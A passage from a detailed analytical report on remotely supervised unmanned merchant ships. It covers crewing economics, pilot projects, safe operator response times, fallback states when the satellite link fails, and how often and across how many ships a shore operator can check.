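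The result for remote supervision is less encouraging. In the next stage, the last navigator leaves the ship and a shore centre takes over, again with six ships to an operator. This saves another 216,000 euros a year in crew costs, but the automation and the centre cost between 138,300 and 231,400 euros. Kooij and colleagues accept that this step may bring no gain. This is partly because they allow for shore staff costing up to 59% more than equally skilled seafarers, whereas MUNIN's study based shore salaries on seafarers' pay scales.

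Removing the last engineers pays if the ship has three diesel generators, so it can keep going when one fails. With hydrogen fuel cells, which need less attention, the unmanned ship costs more than the manned one. *A framework for the economic environmental feasibility assessment of short sea shipping* (Dantas and Theotokatos, 2023) cites another study, of a small container ship on the Portuguese coast, which found that the owner had to invest 32% more to get returns similar to those of a conventional ship.

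None of these studies used financial accounts from a working unmanned cargo ship. They make a plausible case for new unmanned ships on suitable routes with suitable fuel, but a poor one for removing the crew and changing nothing else.

### Who is trying it

No merchant ship yet crosses an ocean unmanned with periodic human checks. The most relevant cargo projects still have people aboard. The vessels that sail without people aboard are mostly small craft used for surveying and surveillance.

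The open-ocean project closest to this approach is Korean. In June 2026, four companies agreed to study a 325,000-tonne ore carrier whose bridge could be empty for part of the voyage. They are the owner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation software affiliate Avikus, and ABS, an American classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that they are met). MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes the project as a concept study. Officers would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage.

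Polaris will examine its ships' voyages and measure how long real crews take to respond. Avikus will specify the navigation system, the shipbuilder will work out design changes, and ABS will look for safety problems and conflicts with existing rules. The project will produce a technical publication. The announcement gives no sailing date and mentions no operator ashore, so the people on call would be the crew.

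By MUNIN's figures, an unmanned bridge is worth far less than an unmanned ship, but it is much easier to try. The engineers stay aboard, the ship can keep its usual fuel, and nobody has to board at sea. The navigation system may not cost much extra, since Avikus's existing support system already comes as standard on new HD Hyundai ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The article describes the study as an early test of whether the technology can reduce labour hours as well as improve safety.

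Germany's B ZERO project has a similar aim. Koskinen and colleagues describe a consortium, led by Fraunhofer CML, that is developing a "watch-free" ship with sensors, decision support and a record-keeping system. Because the crew stays aboard, there is no need to work out how many ships one shore operator can handle. In their August 2022 timeline, Küchle and colleagues listed a full-scale test of an unmanned bridge on a container ship for September 2022, but didn't name the project.

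Norwegian companies are closer to removing the crew, but on short routes. The technology company Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen set up Massterly to operate autonomous ships from a centre ashore. Its customers include the grocery distributor ASKO, whose electric vessel *Marit* is meant to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard. In July 2026, Krogness reported that *Marit* still carried two people, who could take control if necessary, while it awaited final approval.

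The planned supervision resembles the arrangement in MUNIN. Krogness describes screens that show a shore crew only the most critical information about several ships. When one ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. Krogness does not say how many ships each operator would supervise or how often someone would check a ship that has raised no alarm.

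The better-known *Yara Birkeland* is a battery-powered container ship built to carry cargo between two Norwegian ports. Kooij and colleagues cite an estimated cost of 30 million euros, about five times that of a conventional ship its size, and attribute much of the difference to the batteries. Küchle and colleagues report that it began operating in November 2021. They also write in their August 2022 study that no fully autonomous vessel was yet in commercial use, so the ship still sailed under some human control.

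Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation supports, has concentrated on coastal shipping. Its demonstrations in early 2022 used ferries and container ships with crews aboard. They tested whether software could navigate a real route, but not whether an operator ashore could safely stop watching between checks.

Companies that operate small unmanned craft have more experience of supervising empty vessels, and they emphasise how much attention people still give these vessels. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at Ocean Infinity, writes that "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended." The company's shore staff oversee several coastal surveillance vessels at once in the Middle East, and he says they monitor activity and intervene when required. He calls this a more demanding way to work because the company must plan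 how to recover from a failure that nobody can reach.

OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, goes further. Its Singapore centre, opened in September 2026, employs qualified master mariners to pilot unmanned survey vessels. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes "continuous professional watchkeeping and oversight rather than unsupervised autonomy". Both companies have a commercial reason to reassure clients, and neither account specifies how long an operator may go without looking at a particular vessel.

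| Project | People aboard | Ships per operator | Human attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris ore carrier (study) | Crew | No shore operator mentioned | Crew on call while the bridge is empty |
| B ZERO (development) | Crew | Not applicable to an empty bridge alone | Crew on call |
| ASKO's *Marit* (July 2026) | Two | Several planned, number not given | Summary screens and alerts planned |
| Ocean Infinity surveillance vessels | None | Several per small team | Active oversight |
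| OMS survey vessels | None | Not given | Continuous watchkeeping |

### What seafarers think

Seafarers, whose work would change, are less enthusiastic than the developers. In March 2026, Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* reported on a study by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the university NTNU. They analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships and sorted them into twelve topics.

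Many answers were about an officer's duties other than steering. Respondents asked who would maintain the equipment, who would evacuate passengers, and how a ship would cope with a total loss of power. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that other ships use. Others wanted backup systems, simple controls, and a long trial period with people aboard.

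Aalberg was surprised by how many worried about their own skills. "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything," one wrote. This complaint about crewed ships applies more strongly to an operator ashore who relies on alarms between checks.

The sample is large and the respondents know the work, but they also have jobs to protect. Open-ended answers can show what people worry about, but the article does not say what share of respondents raised each topic, and the questions covered automation in general, not periodic checks. Respondents to MUNIN's earlier questionnaire, a broader group from the maritime industry, viewed autonomous ships fairly positively. Still, CORDIS reports that close to 60% of them saw preventing accidents from technical failures as the main challenge.

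Aalberg thinks that clearer information and a chance to try the systems could settle some of the doubts, but that others need more research. He also thinks some of the scepticism may come from seafarers feeling that their expertise counts for little. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration has required new autonomous ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026.

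## When is it safe for the operator to look away?

Between checks, a remote operator relies on alarms, which are useful only if they leave enough time to act. *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) expresses this requirement by comparing the time available after an alarm with the time the operator needs to act.

The *maximum response time* is the longest an operator needs after an alert to understand the situation and take control safely. The *minimum deadline* is the shortest time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need a person. The operator may look away only while the minimum deadline is longer than the maximum response time (T_DL > T_MR).

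If an operator may need four minutes to take over, then throughout the operator's absence the automation must be able to rule out trouble for more than the next four minutes. When it no longer can, it has to sound the alarm. Rødseth and Wennersberg call automation that works within this limit *constrained autonomy*. The prediction has to be reliable, and a designer still has to decide how often it may be wrong.

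An ordinary autopilot, which holds a ship on a set course, shows when an officer can look away. If the officer knows that the way ahead will be clear for long enough, the autopilot can steer alone. If there are obstacles around, the officer has to keep judging whether the course is still safe. If the autopilot is connected to a radar that warns of any danger well in advance, the officer can do something else until the warning comes. The autopilot does the same job in all three cases, but the officer has different grounds for trusting it.

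For this reason, Rødseth and Wennersberg reject the numbered scales of autonomy common in shipping, such as the seven levels of the classification society Lloyd's Register. They argue that a function either can or cannot run without human attention in the present conditions.

### Three ways to share control

The two times define three modes of cooperation between the operator and the automation.

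| Mode | When it applies | Timing condition | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Conditions are outside those the automation can handle | Deadline zero, response time zero | Stays in control, ready to act at once |
| Operator assisted | The automation can handle the conditions but cannot tell for how long | Deadline above zero but unknown, response time zero | Stays in control and pays continuous attention, with short absences at the operator's own judgement |
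| Constrained autonomous | The automation can give a warning in time | Deadline longer than response time | Is free to do other things until an alert |

The zero response times are requirements, not measurements. They mean that the operator has to be able to step in immediately.

When an officer on a quiet ocean watch lets the autopilot steer while fetching a coffee, the ship is in the operator-assisted mode. The ship may well be safe for another hour, but nothing aboard can calculate that, so the officer has to judge it. The timing condition for this mode is slightly inconsistent because it requires a response in zero time, which is impossible for someone away from the controls.

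Constrained autonomy covers a narrower range of conditions than the automation can handle. Suppose a navigation system can cope with waves of up to four metres. If it alerted the operator only when waves reached that height, the operator would have to take over at once, so it has to send the alert while the waves are still growing.

A ship has many functions besides navigation, each with its own deadline. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, take the shortest of these as the deadline for the whole ship. If the navigation software can rule out trouble for 40 minutes but the engine software can do so for only five, the operator's deadline is five minutes.

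In this scheme, a handover from automation to operator is a normal part of running the ship. A fallback state is for when the automation and the operator together cannot keep the ship within its operational envelope, the stated limits within which it can work safely.

### How long does a person need?

Rødseth and Wennersberg think that an operator in a shore centre would very likely need less than a minute to take back control. They start from driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough to take back control of a car, though they acknowledge that a ship's operator builds an understanding of the situation differently. They assume a centre like MUNIN's, with at most six ships per operator. They suggest 20 minutes for a crew asleep in their cabins with no backup ashore.

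The 2021 paper by Rødseth and colleagues gives similar figures of about one minute for somebody awake but busy with another task and about 20 minutes for somebody asleep. The figures in both papers are judgements, not measured times.

In the conference paper *No-one in control* (2021), Porathe asks whether an operator should be able to take over in six seconds or six minutes. He expects engineers to prefer a short time, because they could then leave difficult problems to the operator, and human factors specialists to point out that the operator may be distracted or tired.

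A survey of ships' captains supports the longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified captains how long it takes to reach the bridge after the watch officer calls, work out what is wrong and decide what to do. They treated an ordinary ship as if it were autonomous, since it runs without input from an off-bridge captain until that call. The captain's task is then much like a remote operator's after an alarm.

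| Type of call | Average time until ready to decide or take control (minutes) | Average time available (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 | Not given |
| Emergency calls in general | 2.9 | Not given |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 | 8.1 |

The safety condition depends on the longest response time. The captains' answers left time to spare on average, but the longest were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. A captain who takes 10 minutes would be too late in an emergency that allows 8.1 minutes. Nine of the 47 captains gave five minutes as their emergency response time, during which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The correlation between a captain's experience and response time was almost exactly zero.

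The survey is limited because the captains were estimating from memory and the sample was small, with only 37 people answering every question. Their times also include the walk to the bridge, whereas a remote operator may already be sitting at the controls. Wróbel and colleagues cite other studies that put a takeover at around 20 seconds or more for somebody already in the control room.

A captain can have the officer on the bridge explain the problem, but a remote operator can't. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective, and 11 called the alarms ineffective. An operator taking over an unmanned ship would have only the information the automation provides, at least at first.

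The operator may also be busy with another ship. Porathe imagines a ship that calls for help and is told, as on a telephone helpline, that all operators are busy. The maximum response time has to include this wait. "Less than a minute" therefore seems plausible for an alert operator with nothing else to do, but too short as a maximum for a centre where each operator looks after six ships.

### Two encounters at sea

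The following example uses illustrative distances and speeds to show what these times mean at sea. One knot is one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) per hour.

Two large ships approach each other with a closing speed of 30 knots. They detect each other at 12 nautical miles, 24 minutes before they would meet. If evasive action has to start when they are 4 miles apart, the remaining 8 miles allow 16 minutes. That is enough for a shore operator who needs one minute, but not for a sleeping crew who need 20.

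A small boat is harder to detect. Suppose the ship's sensors first pick it up at 3 miles, the two vessels are closing at 18 knots, and the ship must act by the time they are 1.5 miles apart. That leaves five minutes between detection and the latest time to act.

| Longest response time | Large ship, 16 minutes available | Small boat, 5 minutes available |
|---|---|---|
| Shore operator by Rødseth and Wennersberg's estimate: 1 minute | Enough | Enough |
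| Slowest captain in Wróbel and colleagues' survey: 10 minutes | Enough | Too late |
| Sleeping crew: 20 minutes | Too late | Too late |

The same arithmetic gives the minimum detection range a ship needs, which is the distance at which it must act plus the distance by which the gap shrinks during the response time. For the sleeping crew and the large ship, this is 4 miles plus 10, or 14 miles. For the captain with a 10-minute response time and the small boat, it is 1.5 miles plus 3, or 4.5 miles. Any time the software spends identifying the object increases the range needed. Rødseth and Wennersberg think a 20-minute deadline may be feasible in the open sea, in fair weather and with a good long-range radar. The example suggests that they are right to attach all three conditions.

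The deadline depends on the least visible hazard that the ship might plausibly meet, so an empty radar screen does not lengthen it much. A small boat could appear at 3 miles at any moment, and the ship would then have five minutes. In waters where small boats are likely, the minimum deadline is always five minutes, however far away the sensors can detect a tanker.

Looking away is therefore safer in the middle of the ocean, where small boats are rare, although yachts do cross it. The deadline also changes with the weather. If rain or high waves cut the sensors' detection range for the small boat from 3 miles to 2, the time available falls from five minutes to less than two.

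### Can the automation tell when it will need help?

The calculation works only if the automation detects in time that it will need a person. This is the weakest premise in the argument for constrained autonomy.

Suppose the sensors miss the small boat. The software then calculates a deadline that seems to leave plenty of time, and the rule allows the operator to look away, even though the five minutes are already running out. The timing condition appears to hold because the software left the boat out of its calculation.

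Misclassification can have the same effect. If the software detects the boat but classifies it as a buoy, it will predict that the object will stay where it is and may plan to pass close by without raising an alarm. Even when the software detects a problem, it can misdiagnose it. Porathe warns in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021) that the operator's alert screen would then display irrelevant information and waste some of the little time available.

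Other people's decisions add a different kind of uncertainty. Rødseth and colleagues write that it is generally impossible to know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. In the example of the two large ships, an operator who may need 10 minutes has to receive the alert when the ships are 9 miles apart. But it may become clear only at 5 miles, two minutes before the 4-mile point, that the other ship will not give way.

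A cautious designer could make the software call the operator at 9 miles in every encounter like this. Most of those calls would be unnecessary, and they would soon exceed the one call per 1,000 hours that MUNIN's planners expected. If the software waited longer before calling, it would make fewer unnecessary calls, but some would come too late.

Automation can also reach its limit without warning. Porathe gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked all three of the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed, including the spares, and the automation suddenly handed control to the pilots, who couldn't make sense of their displays. In Rødseth and Wennersberg's terms, the deadline instantly dropped to zero.

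Under IMO's 2026 code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its design conditions. This is fairly easy when an instrument can measure those conditions, such as wind speed, but much harder when the system relies on software that has learned from examples. In *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (2022), Murray, Rødseth and colleagues note that AI performs well only in situations that its training or programming covers, so its true performance is difficult to quantify. This is also a difficulty for constrained autonomy, of which Rødseth is the main proponent.

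People don't always know when to call for help either. The captains Wróbel and colleagues surveyed most often named collision avoidance as their most stressful kind of call, even though they must have dealt with many such encounters. The researchers suspect that the watch officers had called the captains too late. So the automation does not need perfect judgement about when to call to match a junior officer. But nobody has yet measured how often it would fail to call, and a fault that raises no alarm lasts until somebody looks.

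### Hazards that depend on meaning

Ordinary software has trouble recognizing some hazards even when they are in plain view. A typical detector is trained to recognize a fixed list of object types, such as ships and buoys. Collision-avoidance software then uses the objects' positions and movements. Neither program can infer that a certain blue and white flag means divers are in the water, or that a boat should keep away from a burning quay.

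In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models could help. These AI models are trained on large collections of images and text and can describe what a picture shows. The researchers used one model to raise an alarm when a scene looked unusual and another to choose a safe manoeuvre until an operator took over.

The alarm uses a model to sum up each camera image in one sentence. Software compares the meaning of that sentence with descriptions of 1,000 normal scenes and raises an alert if even the closest match is too different. In a small test, it caught all 10 artificial hazards, including a dock on fire and floating containers. It also raised false alarms on about 4% of 100 normal images.

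The system can check an image every one or two seconds, so if 4% of images set off an alarm, the operator would get more than 70 alarms an hour from a single ship. Consecutive images look alike, so the alarms would come in clusters, but there would still need to be far fewer of them before one person could look after six ships.

The main test began after an alert had gone out. The model received one camera image on which software had drawn up to 15 short, numbered paths across open water. It had to describe the hazard and then either pick a path or hold the boat's position. The researchers used 40 harbour scenes: ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs to real photographs with an AI image editor.

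Another language model graded the descriptions against answers written by people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best models scored 0.87, but even the faster of them took 30 seconds, long enough for a ship at 16 knots to travel about 250 metres. A faster model scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

The models failed most often in scenes with small, inconspicuous hazards. The worst quarter of all answers included 64% of those about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook the flag or the person for a buoy or background clutter. Some of these answers still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator could read sensible advice from a model that had not noticed the hazard.

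Choosing a path was harder than describing the scene. At least 11 people judged which paths were acceptable in each scene. The best model picked an acceptable path in 68% of scenes. Always going as far right as possible was acceptable in 50%, and always holding position in 45%. The margins of error overlap because there were only 40 scenes. In simulations of the fire scenes, the model's choices took the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire within a minute, while keeping straight on brought it about 4 metres closer.

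The team also tested the system on the water, in five runs with a five-metre boat. The model chose a path and an operator then took over by joystick, as planned. But a person triggered the alert, so the runs did not test whether the system could detect the hazard itself. The study did not cover darkness, rain or spray, and conditions in a sheltered harbour are very different from those on an ocean crossing at 16 knots.

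Christensen and colleagues used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models have since replaced them and may well do better. They could recognise more kinds of trouble and keep the ship safe for longer while the operator gets ready, which would extend the deadline. But the basic problem would remain, because a model won't alert the operator to a swimmer it has mistaken for a buoy.

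### When the link fails

The discussion so far assumes that the alarm always reaches the shore. If the satellite link fails, even an attentive operator cannot respond. The response time then has no upper limit, so the ship can no longer meet the condition for constrained autonomy, however long the deadline.

In MUNIN's design, both ends would soon notice a lost link because the ship sends a short message every four seconds. The dangerous case is a link that fails just when the ship needs help. Porathe considers this likely enough that designers have to plan for it. He says in the Hansa excerpt that "we must always assume that the ROC [remote operations centre] could be unmanned", so the ship always needs a plan that it can carry out with nobody ashore.

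Rødseth and colleagues describe how the automation could alert the operator to intervene when traffic becomes too dense for it to handle, and keep steering while it waits. If nobody takes over by the deadline, the ship enters a fallback state. In their example, it stops and holds position until an operator takes control.

Stopping the ship is not always safe, because it may drift into danger. An ordinary bulk carrier lacks the thrusters needed to hold its position, and it can anchor only where the water is shallow enough. Christensen and colleagues' harbour scenes provide modest evidence that stopping is not always acceptable. The human judges accepted holding position in only 45% of them, even though the boat was small and could stop easily.

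Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, criticises the project's plan for a ship to stop when it loses contact. He thinks the right response depends on where the ship is. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, it could stay on course for a while and wait for the link to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it could check for vessels coming up behind it on the right, leave the lane, and then anchor or hold its position with thrusters. It would also broadcast recorded messages on the radio channel that ships monitor for distress calls, and hoist signals to warn others.

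The name for these states has changed as ideas about them have changed. In 2021, Rødseth and colleagues used the term "minimum risk condition", because a ship at sea may have no fully safe state to go to. By 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg preferred "fallback", the term in an international standard for autonomous ships. A fallback state only has to avoid intolerable risk, so it need not be the safest state possible.

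IMO's code takes the same approach. Designers should define fallback states in advance, assess them for risk and make them testable. A ship may have several, since different failures may need different responses. If contact is lost after a security incident, such as a cyberattack, the ship should enter a suitable fallback state and be able to stay in it until secure communication returns. For other losses of connection, it should enter a fallback state "when necessary", which would allow Porathe's ship to keep to its course in an empty ocean.

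Porathe wants the ship to do whatever is best in the circumstances, while IMO wants responses that have been planned and tested beforehand. These are compatible if the plans cover the circumstances. A ship could carry one plan for the open ocean and another for a traffic lane, and its software would only have to choose between them. That choice still depends on sensor data, so if a sensor fault has caused the trouble, the software may pick the wrong plan, and nobody can correct it while the link is down.

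The code calls the worst outcome an "unsafe state", in which a system is working outside its envelope but has not entered a fallback state. A ship that does not detect that it has left its envelope would be in this state, because nothing would trigger its fallback plan.

An outage also cuts off the operator's camera and radar pictures, and by the time they return the operator may have lost track of what the ship is doing. Porathe proposes running a copy of the ship's decision-making software ashore, with the same information as the original. If the link fails, the copy keeps running and shows what the ship is probably doing. Near a coast, land stations could add the positions that nearby ships broadcast. The copy would gradually become less accurate, and the operator could not send commands through it, but it might shorten the time the operator needs to take over once the link returns. Porathe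 describes this as a concept and has not tested it with operators.

There is still a reason to have an operator even if, as Porathe argues, the ship must always be able to manage alone, because he accepts that no system will ever have a plan for everything. Rødseth and Wennersberg add that once a centre exists, it is usually cheaper to leave the rarer and more complicated situations to a person than to build automation that can handle them all. A fallback state can limit the harm for a while, but somebody will most likely have to get the ship working again afterwards, or send a tug to fetch it.

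## How often must someone look?

The timing condition does nothing about silent faults, so scheduled checks have to catch them before they do damage.

### What a check can catch

When a pressure sensor's readings slowly drift upwards, its panel stays green, but an operator who opens the engine page may notice that the pressure no longer fits the engine's speed and temperature. A slow leak can stay below its alarm level for days if a pump keeps emptying the well, though the pump will run more and more often. A poor choice of route can take a ship into seas that the latest forecast shows to be rough, even though nothing is broken and the ship is following its plan exactly.

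A failed alarm system is harder to detect because the dashboard looks the same as it does when the ship is healthy. The operator has to compare the raw readings with the alarm thresholds, or set off a test alarm and see whether it arrives.

Some problems do raise alarms, but the alarms seem to resolve themselves. Porathe describes how the generators on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil between 05:00 and 09:00 on the day the ship lost power. The oil tanks were only 28–40% full, and the oil sloshed as the ship rolled. Crew in the engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. The next alarm came at 13:37, and the ship blacked out at 13:58. The afternoon alarms gave the crew about 20 minutes' warning, but someone could have noticed the pattern in the morning alarms almost five hours before the blackout.

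People aboard saw all 18 alarms, so human attention alone was not enough. A scheduled check would have helped only if somebody had used it to ask why the same alarm kept coming back.

### What a remote check misses

In his slides on the MUNIN control centre, Rødseth lists "loss of ship senses" among the design problems. An engineer walking through the machinery might smell hot insulation, feel a new vibration underfoot or see a wet patch below a pipe. Someone checking remotely will miss these signs unless the designers fitted a sensor in the right place.

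Video needs more bandwidth than radar or the ship's measurements. In *Evaluation of ship to shore communication links*, Rødseth and Kvamstad (2012) allowed 32 kilobits per second for the measurements, 75 for radar and 3,000 for high-definition video. Their 128-kilobit backup link could carry the measurements and radar but not the video. Satellite links have improved since then, but an operator checking the ship over a weak backup link could still have no video of what the radar has detected.

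Satellite positioning is another weak point. Rødseth and Kvamstad warn that an attacker can jam it or feed the ship a false position, which may look normal on the chart. Near land, the operator can check the position against the coastline on the radar, but in mid-ocean there is no coastline to use.

The operator may also lack the knowledge to recognise a bad route. Porathe says his great-grandfather, who commanded a coastal steamer in the 1930s, knew where to find smooth water in a westerly storm off Islandsberg, on the Swedish west coast. It lay 40 to 50 metres from the cliff, where the waves cancelled each other out. Some local knowledge is in print, such as the British sailing directions that describe Hustadvika, where *Viking Sky* lost power, as notoriously dangerous. But an operator who has neither sailed there nor read the directions could study the route for ten minutes and find nothing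 wrong.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an operator checks a ship every T hours, and each check has a chance p of revealing a fault that is present. A fault can start at any moment between two checks, so on average the next check comes T/2 hours later. If p is one half, it takes two checks on average to notice the fault, just as it takes two tosses on average to get heads. In general it takes 1/p checks. The first comes after T/2 hours, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 checks adds another T hours. The mean time undetected is therefore:

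T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

The table applies this to a ship sailing at 15 knots that develops one silent fault every 2,000 hours, or about every twelve weeks. This fault rate is only an illustration, since there is no fleet of unmanned merchant ships from which to measure a real rate.

| Time between checks | Chance that a check reveals the fault | Mean time undetected | Distance sailed | Share of time with an unseen fault |
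|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% | 2 hours | 30 nautical miles | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6 hours | 90 nautical miles | 0.3% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 3 hours | 45 nautical miles | 0.15% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 7 hours | 105 nautical miles | 0.35% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.5 hours | 22.5 nautical miles | 0.075% |

When checks are four hours apart and each catches half the faults present, making every check perfect would help more than doubling the number of checks. Doubling the number can even delay detection. If the operator halves the time spent on each check to do twice as many, and the chance of noticing a fault also halves, the average fault goes unnoticed for seven hours instead of six.

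Averages also don't show how long the worst cases last. If checks are four hours apart and each has a 50% chance of detecting a fault, one fault in eight is missed three times in a row and lasts at least 12 hours.

The formula's weakest assumption is that the chance of finding a fault at each check is independent of earlier checks. Somebody who overlooks a fault at noon may overlook it at four for the same reason, and some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults have a 90% chance of discovery at each check and the other half only 10%. The average chance is still 50%, but the hard faults go unnoticed for 38 hours on average and the easy ones for about two and a half. The overall mean is about 20 hours, more than three times what the formula gives for p = 0.5. Repeated checks also cannot find a fault that does not show up in the data.

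A change of operator could help, because a second person may notice what the first one misses. To avoid night shifts, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest a chain of control centres around the world that pass ships along, so that the centre in charge always has daylight. Each handover would also bring in a new operator.

Whether 0.3% is small depends on the fault. Suppose every silent fault disabled the alarm system, and a ship needed help once in 1,000 hours, as MUNIN's planners expected. A single ship would then need help while its alarms were not working about once in 38 years of sailing. A centre with 100 ships would have such a case every four or five months.

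### How fast things change and what a look costs

Psychologists and engineers studied how often people should look at instruments long before anyone proposed unmanned merchant ships. In the best-known experiments, John Senders had people watch several dials whose pointers moved at different speeds. *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) summarises one result, in which five people watched six dials and looked more often at the pointers that fluctuated faster. The relationship was nearly linear.

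*Expectancy or Salience?* explains that Senders connected this with the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem. According to the theorem, one must measure a changing signal more than twice in each of its fastest cycles to reconstruct it. If an engine temperature can rise and fall once an hour, someone tracking it must look more often than every half hour.

Usually, though, an operator only needs to know that the temperature will stay below its limit until the next look, and doesn't need to reconstruct the whole signal. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* describes three models of how people choose when to look. In the conditional model, the wait depends on the last reading, so an operator would check again sooner if the temperature was close to its limit than if it was far below.

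Senders's results have held up in a repeat with modern eye-tracking equipment. In *Expectancy or Salience?*, 33 participants did the dial task with and without their peripheral vision. Without it, they no longer shared their attention well between the dials, which suggests that people partly notice fast pointers out of the corner of the eye. This matters for a shore centre because MUNIN's operator sees the coloured flags of all six ships together but has to open the detailed data one ship at a time, and so can't notice a worrying trend in one ship's data while reading another's.

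Looking also has a cost, because time spent on one ship is time taken from another. Around 1970, engineers began to calculate the best interval by weighing the cost of each look against the cost of acting on old information. The inspection formula gives a simple version. Let a check cost c, let silent faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and let each undetected hour cost h. The total cost per hour is:

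c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2)

This is lowest when:

T = √(c ÷ [λh(1/p − 1/2)])

Suppose a check costs $10 and never misses a fault, faults arise once every 2,000 hours, and each hour a fault goes undetected causes $2,500 of damage on average. The best interval between checks is then four hours. If faults become four times as frequent, it drops to two hours, because the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the fault rate.

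It is hard to decide how often someone must check because nobody knows how much harm a fault does for each hour it goes undetected, and the harm is unlikely to be constant. A ship with a position error may sail safely for a day and then hit a reef.

People who choose when to look may not wait long enough between looks. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal and penalized them for each look and for error. Participants tended to avoid long waits even when waiting was the best strategy. A cautious operator may therefore spend too much time on healthy ships. However, this was a laboratory task, and an operator at the end of a quiet night shift may well wait too long.

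### One interval for engine, weather and traffic?

Engine wear develops over days or weeks, so a daily look at the trend lines may be enough. But a lubrication problem can stop an engine within minutes, so the automation has to monitor oil pressure continuously. A leak could take anywhere from minutes to weeks to become serious, depending on the size of the hole and the capacity of the pumps.

Weather changes over hours. The operator gains little from checking the route against the forecast every ten minutes if the forecast changes only a few times a day. It makes more sense to check whenever a new forecast arrives, and again if the wind or waves at the ship don't match it.

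Traffic changes much faster. In the earlier example of two encounters at sea, the ship had 16 minutes to act after detecting a large ship and five after detecting a small boat. A brief hourly look would have only a 27% chance of falling within the 16 minutes and an 8% chance of falling within the five, and even then much of that time might already have passed. Scheduled checks therefore cannot replace a collision alarm.

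Periodic checks can still show whether the ship's detection system is working. The operator can compare the radar with the positions that nearby ships broadcast, look for salt on the camera lens, and see whether the area is busier than expected when the voyage was planned. These conditions change slowly enough that an hourly check has a fair chance of catching a problem.

A sensible routine would give each check its own interval. An operator might check traffic detection every hour, the route with each new forecast and engine wear once a day, and rely on alarms for anything that changes faster. With a single interval for everything, the operator would check the engine more often than necessary and still check traffic far too rarely to catch a small boat.

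### How many ships can one person check?

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* provides a way to estimate how often someone must look. The number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call the fan-out, depends on the neglect time and the interaction time. The neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and the interaction time is how long the person spends on it at each visit.

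The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a check takes three minutes, and the ship can then go 30 minutes before the next check begins. The fan-out, or the number of ships one person can check, is 30/3 + 1 = 11. If the 30 minutes instead runs from the start of one check to the start of the next, the neglect time between checks is 27 minutes and the fan-out is 27/3 + 1 = 10. MUNIN's routine of ten minutes per ship in every hour gives a fan-out of 50/10 + 1 = 6.

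Fan-out is an upper limit, because it assumes the operator spends the whole shift on checks. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction time grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember the state of each one. If this lengthens each check from three minutes to four, the fan-out falls from 11 to 8.5.

The neglect time also shrinks as the task gets harder, so a ship that can go 30 minutes without attention in mid-ocean may manage only a few minutes near a fishing fleet. Olsen and Goodrich mention that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. Slowing down should do the same for a ship approaching a known hazard, but it won't help if the danger is a faster vessel coming up behind.

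Neglect also affects robots and ships differently. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a neglected robot drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits, so only time is lost. An average neglect time may be good enough for such a robot, but a ship's operator needs to know the shortest one that is at all likely. Olsen and Goodrich also describe a robot that approaches its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. A ship on a poor route could look just as efficient until it meets bad weather.

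An owner can avoid some of this guesswork by measuring fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until another one no longer improves the overall result. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use measured fan-out and how long robots stay active to calculate how much effort each robot takes.

### When two ships call at once

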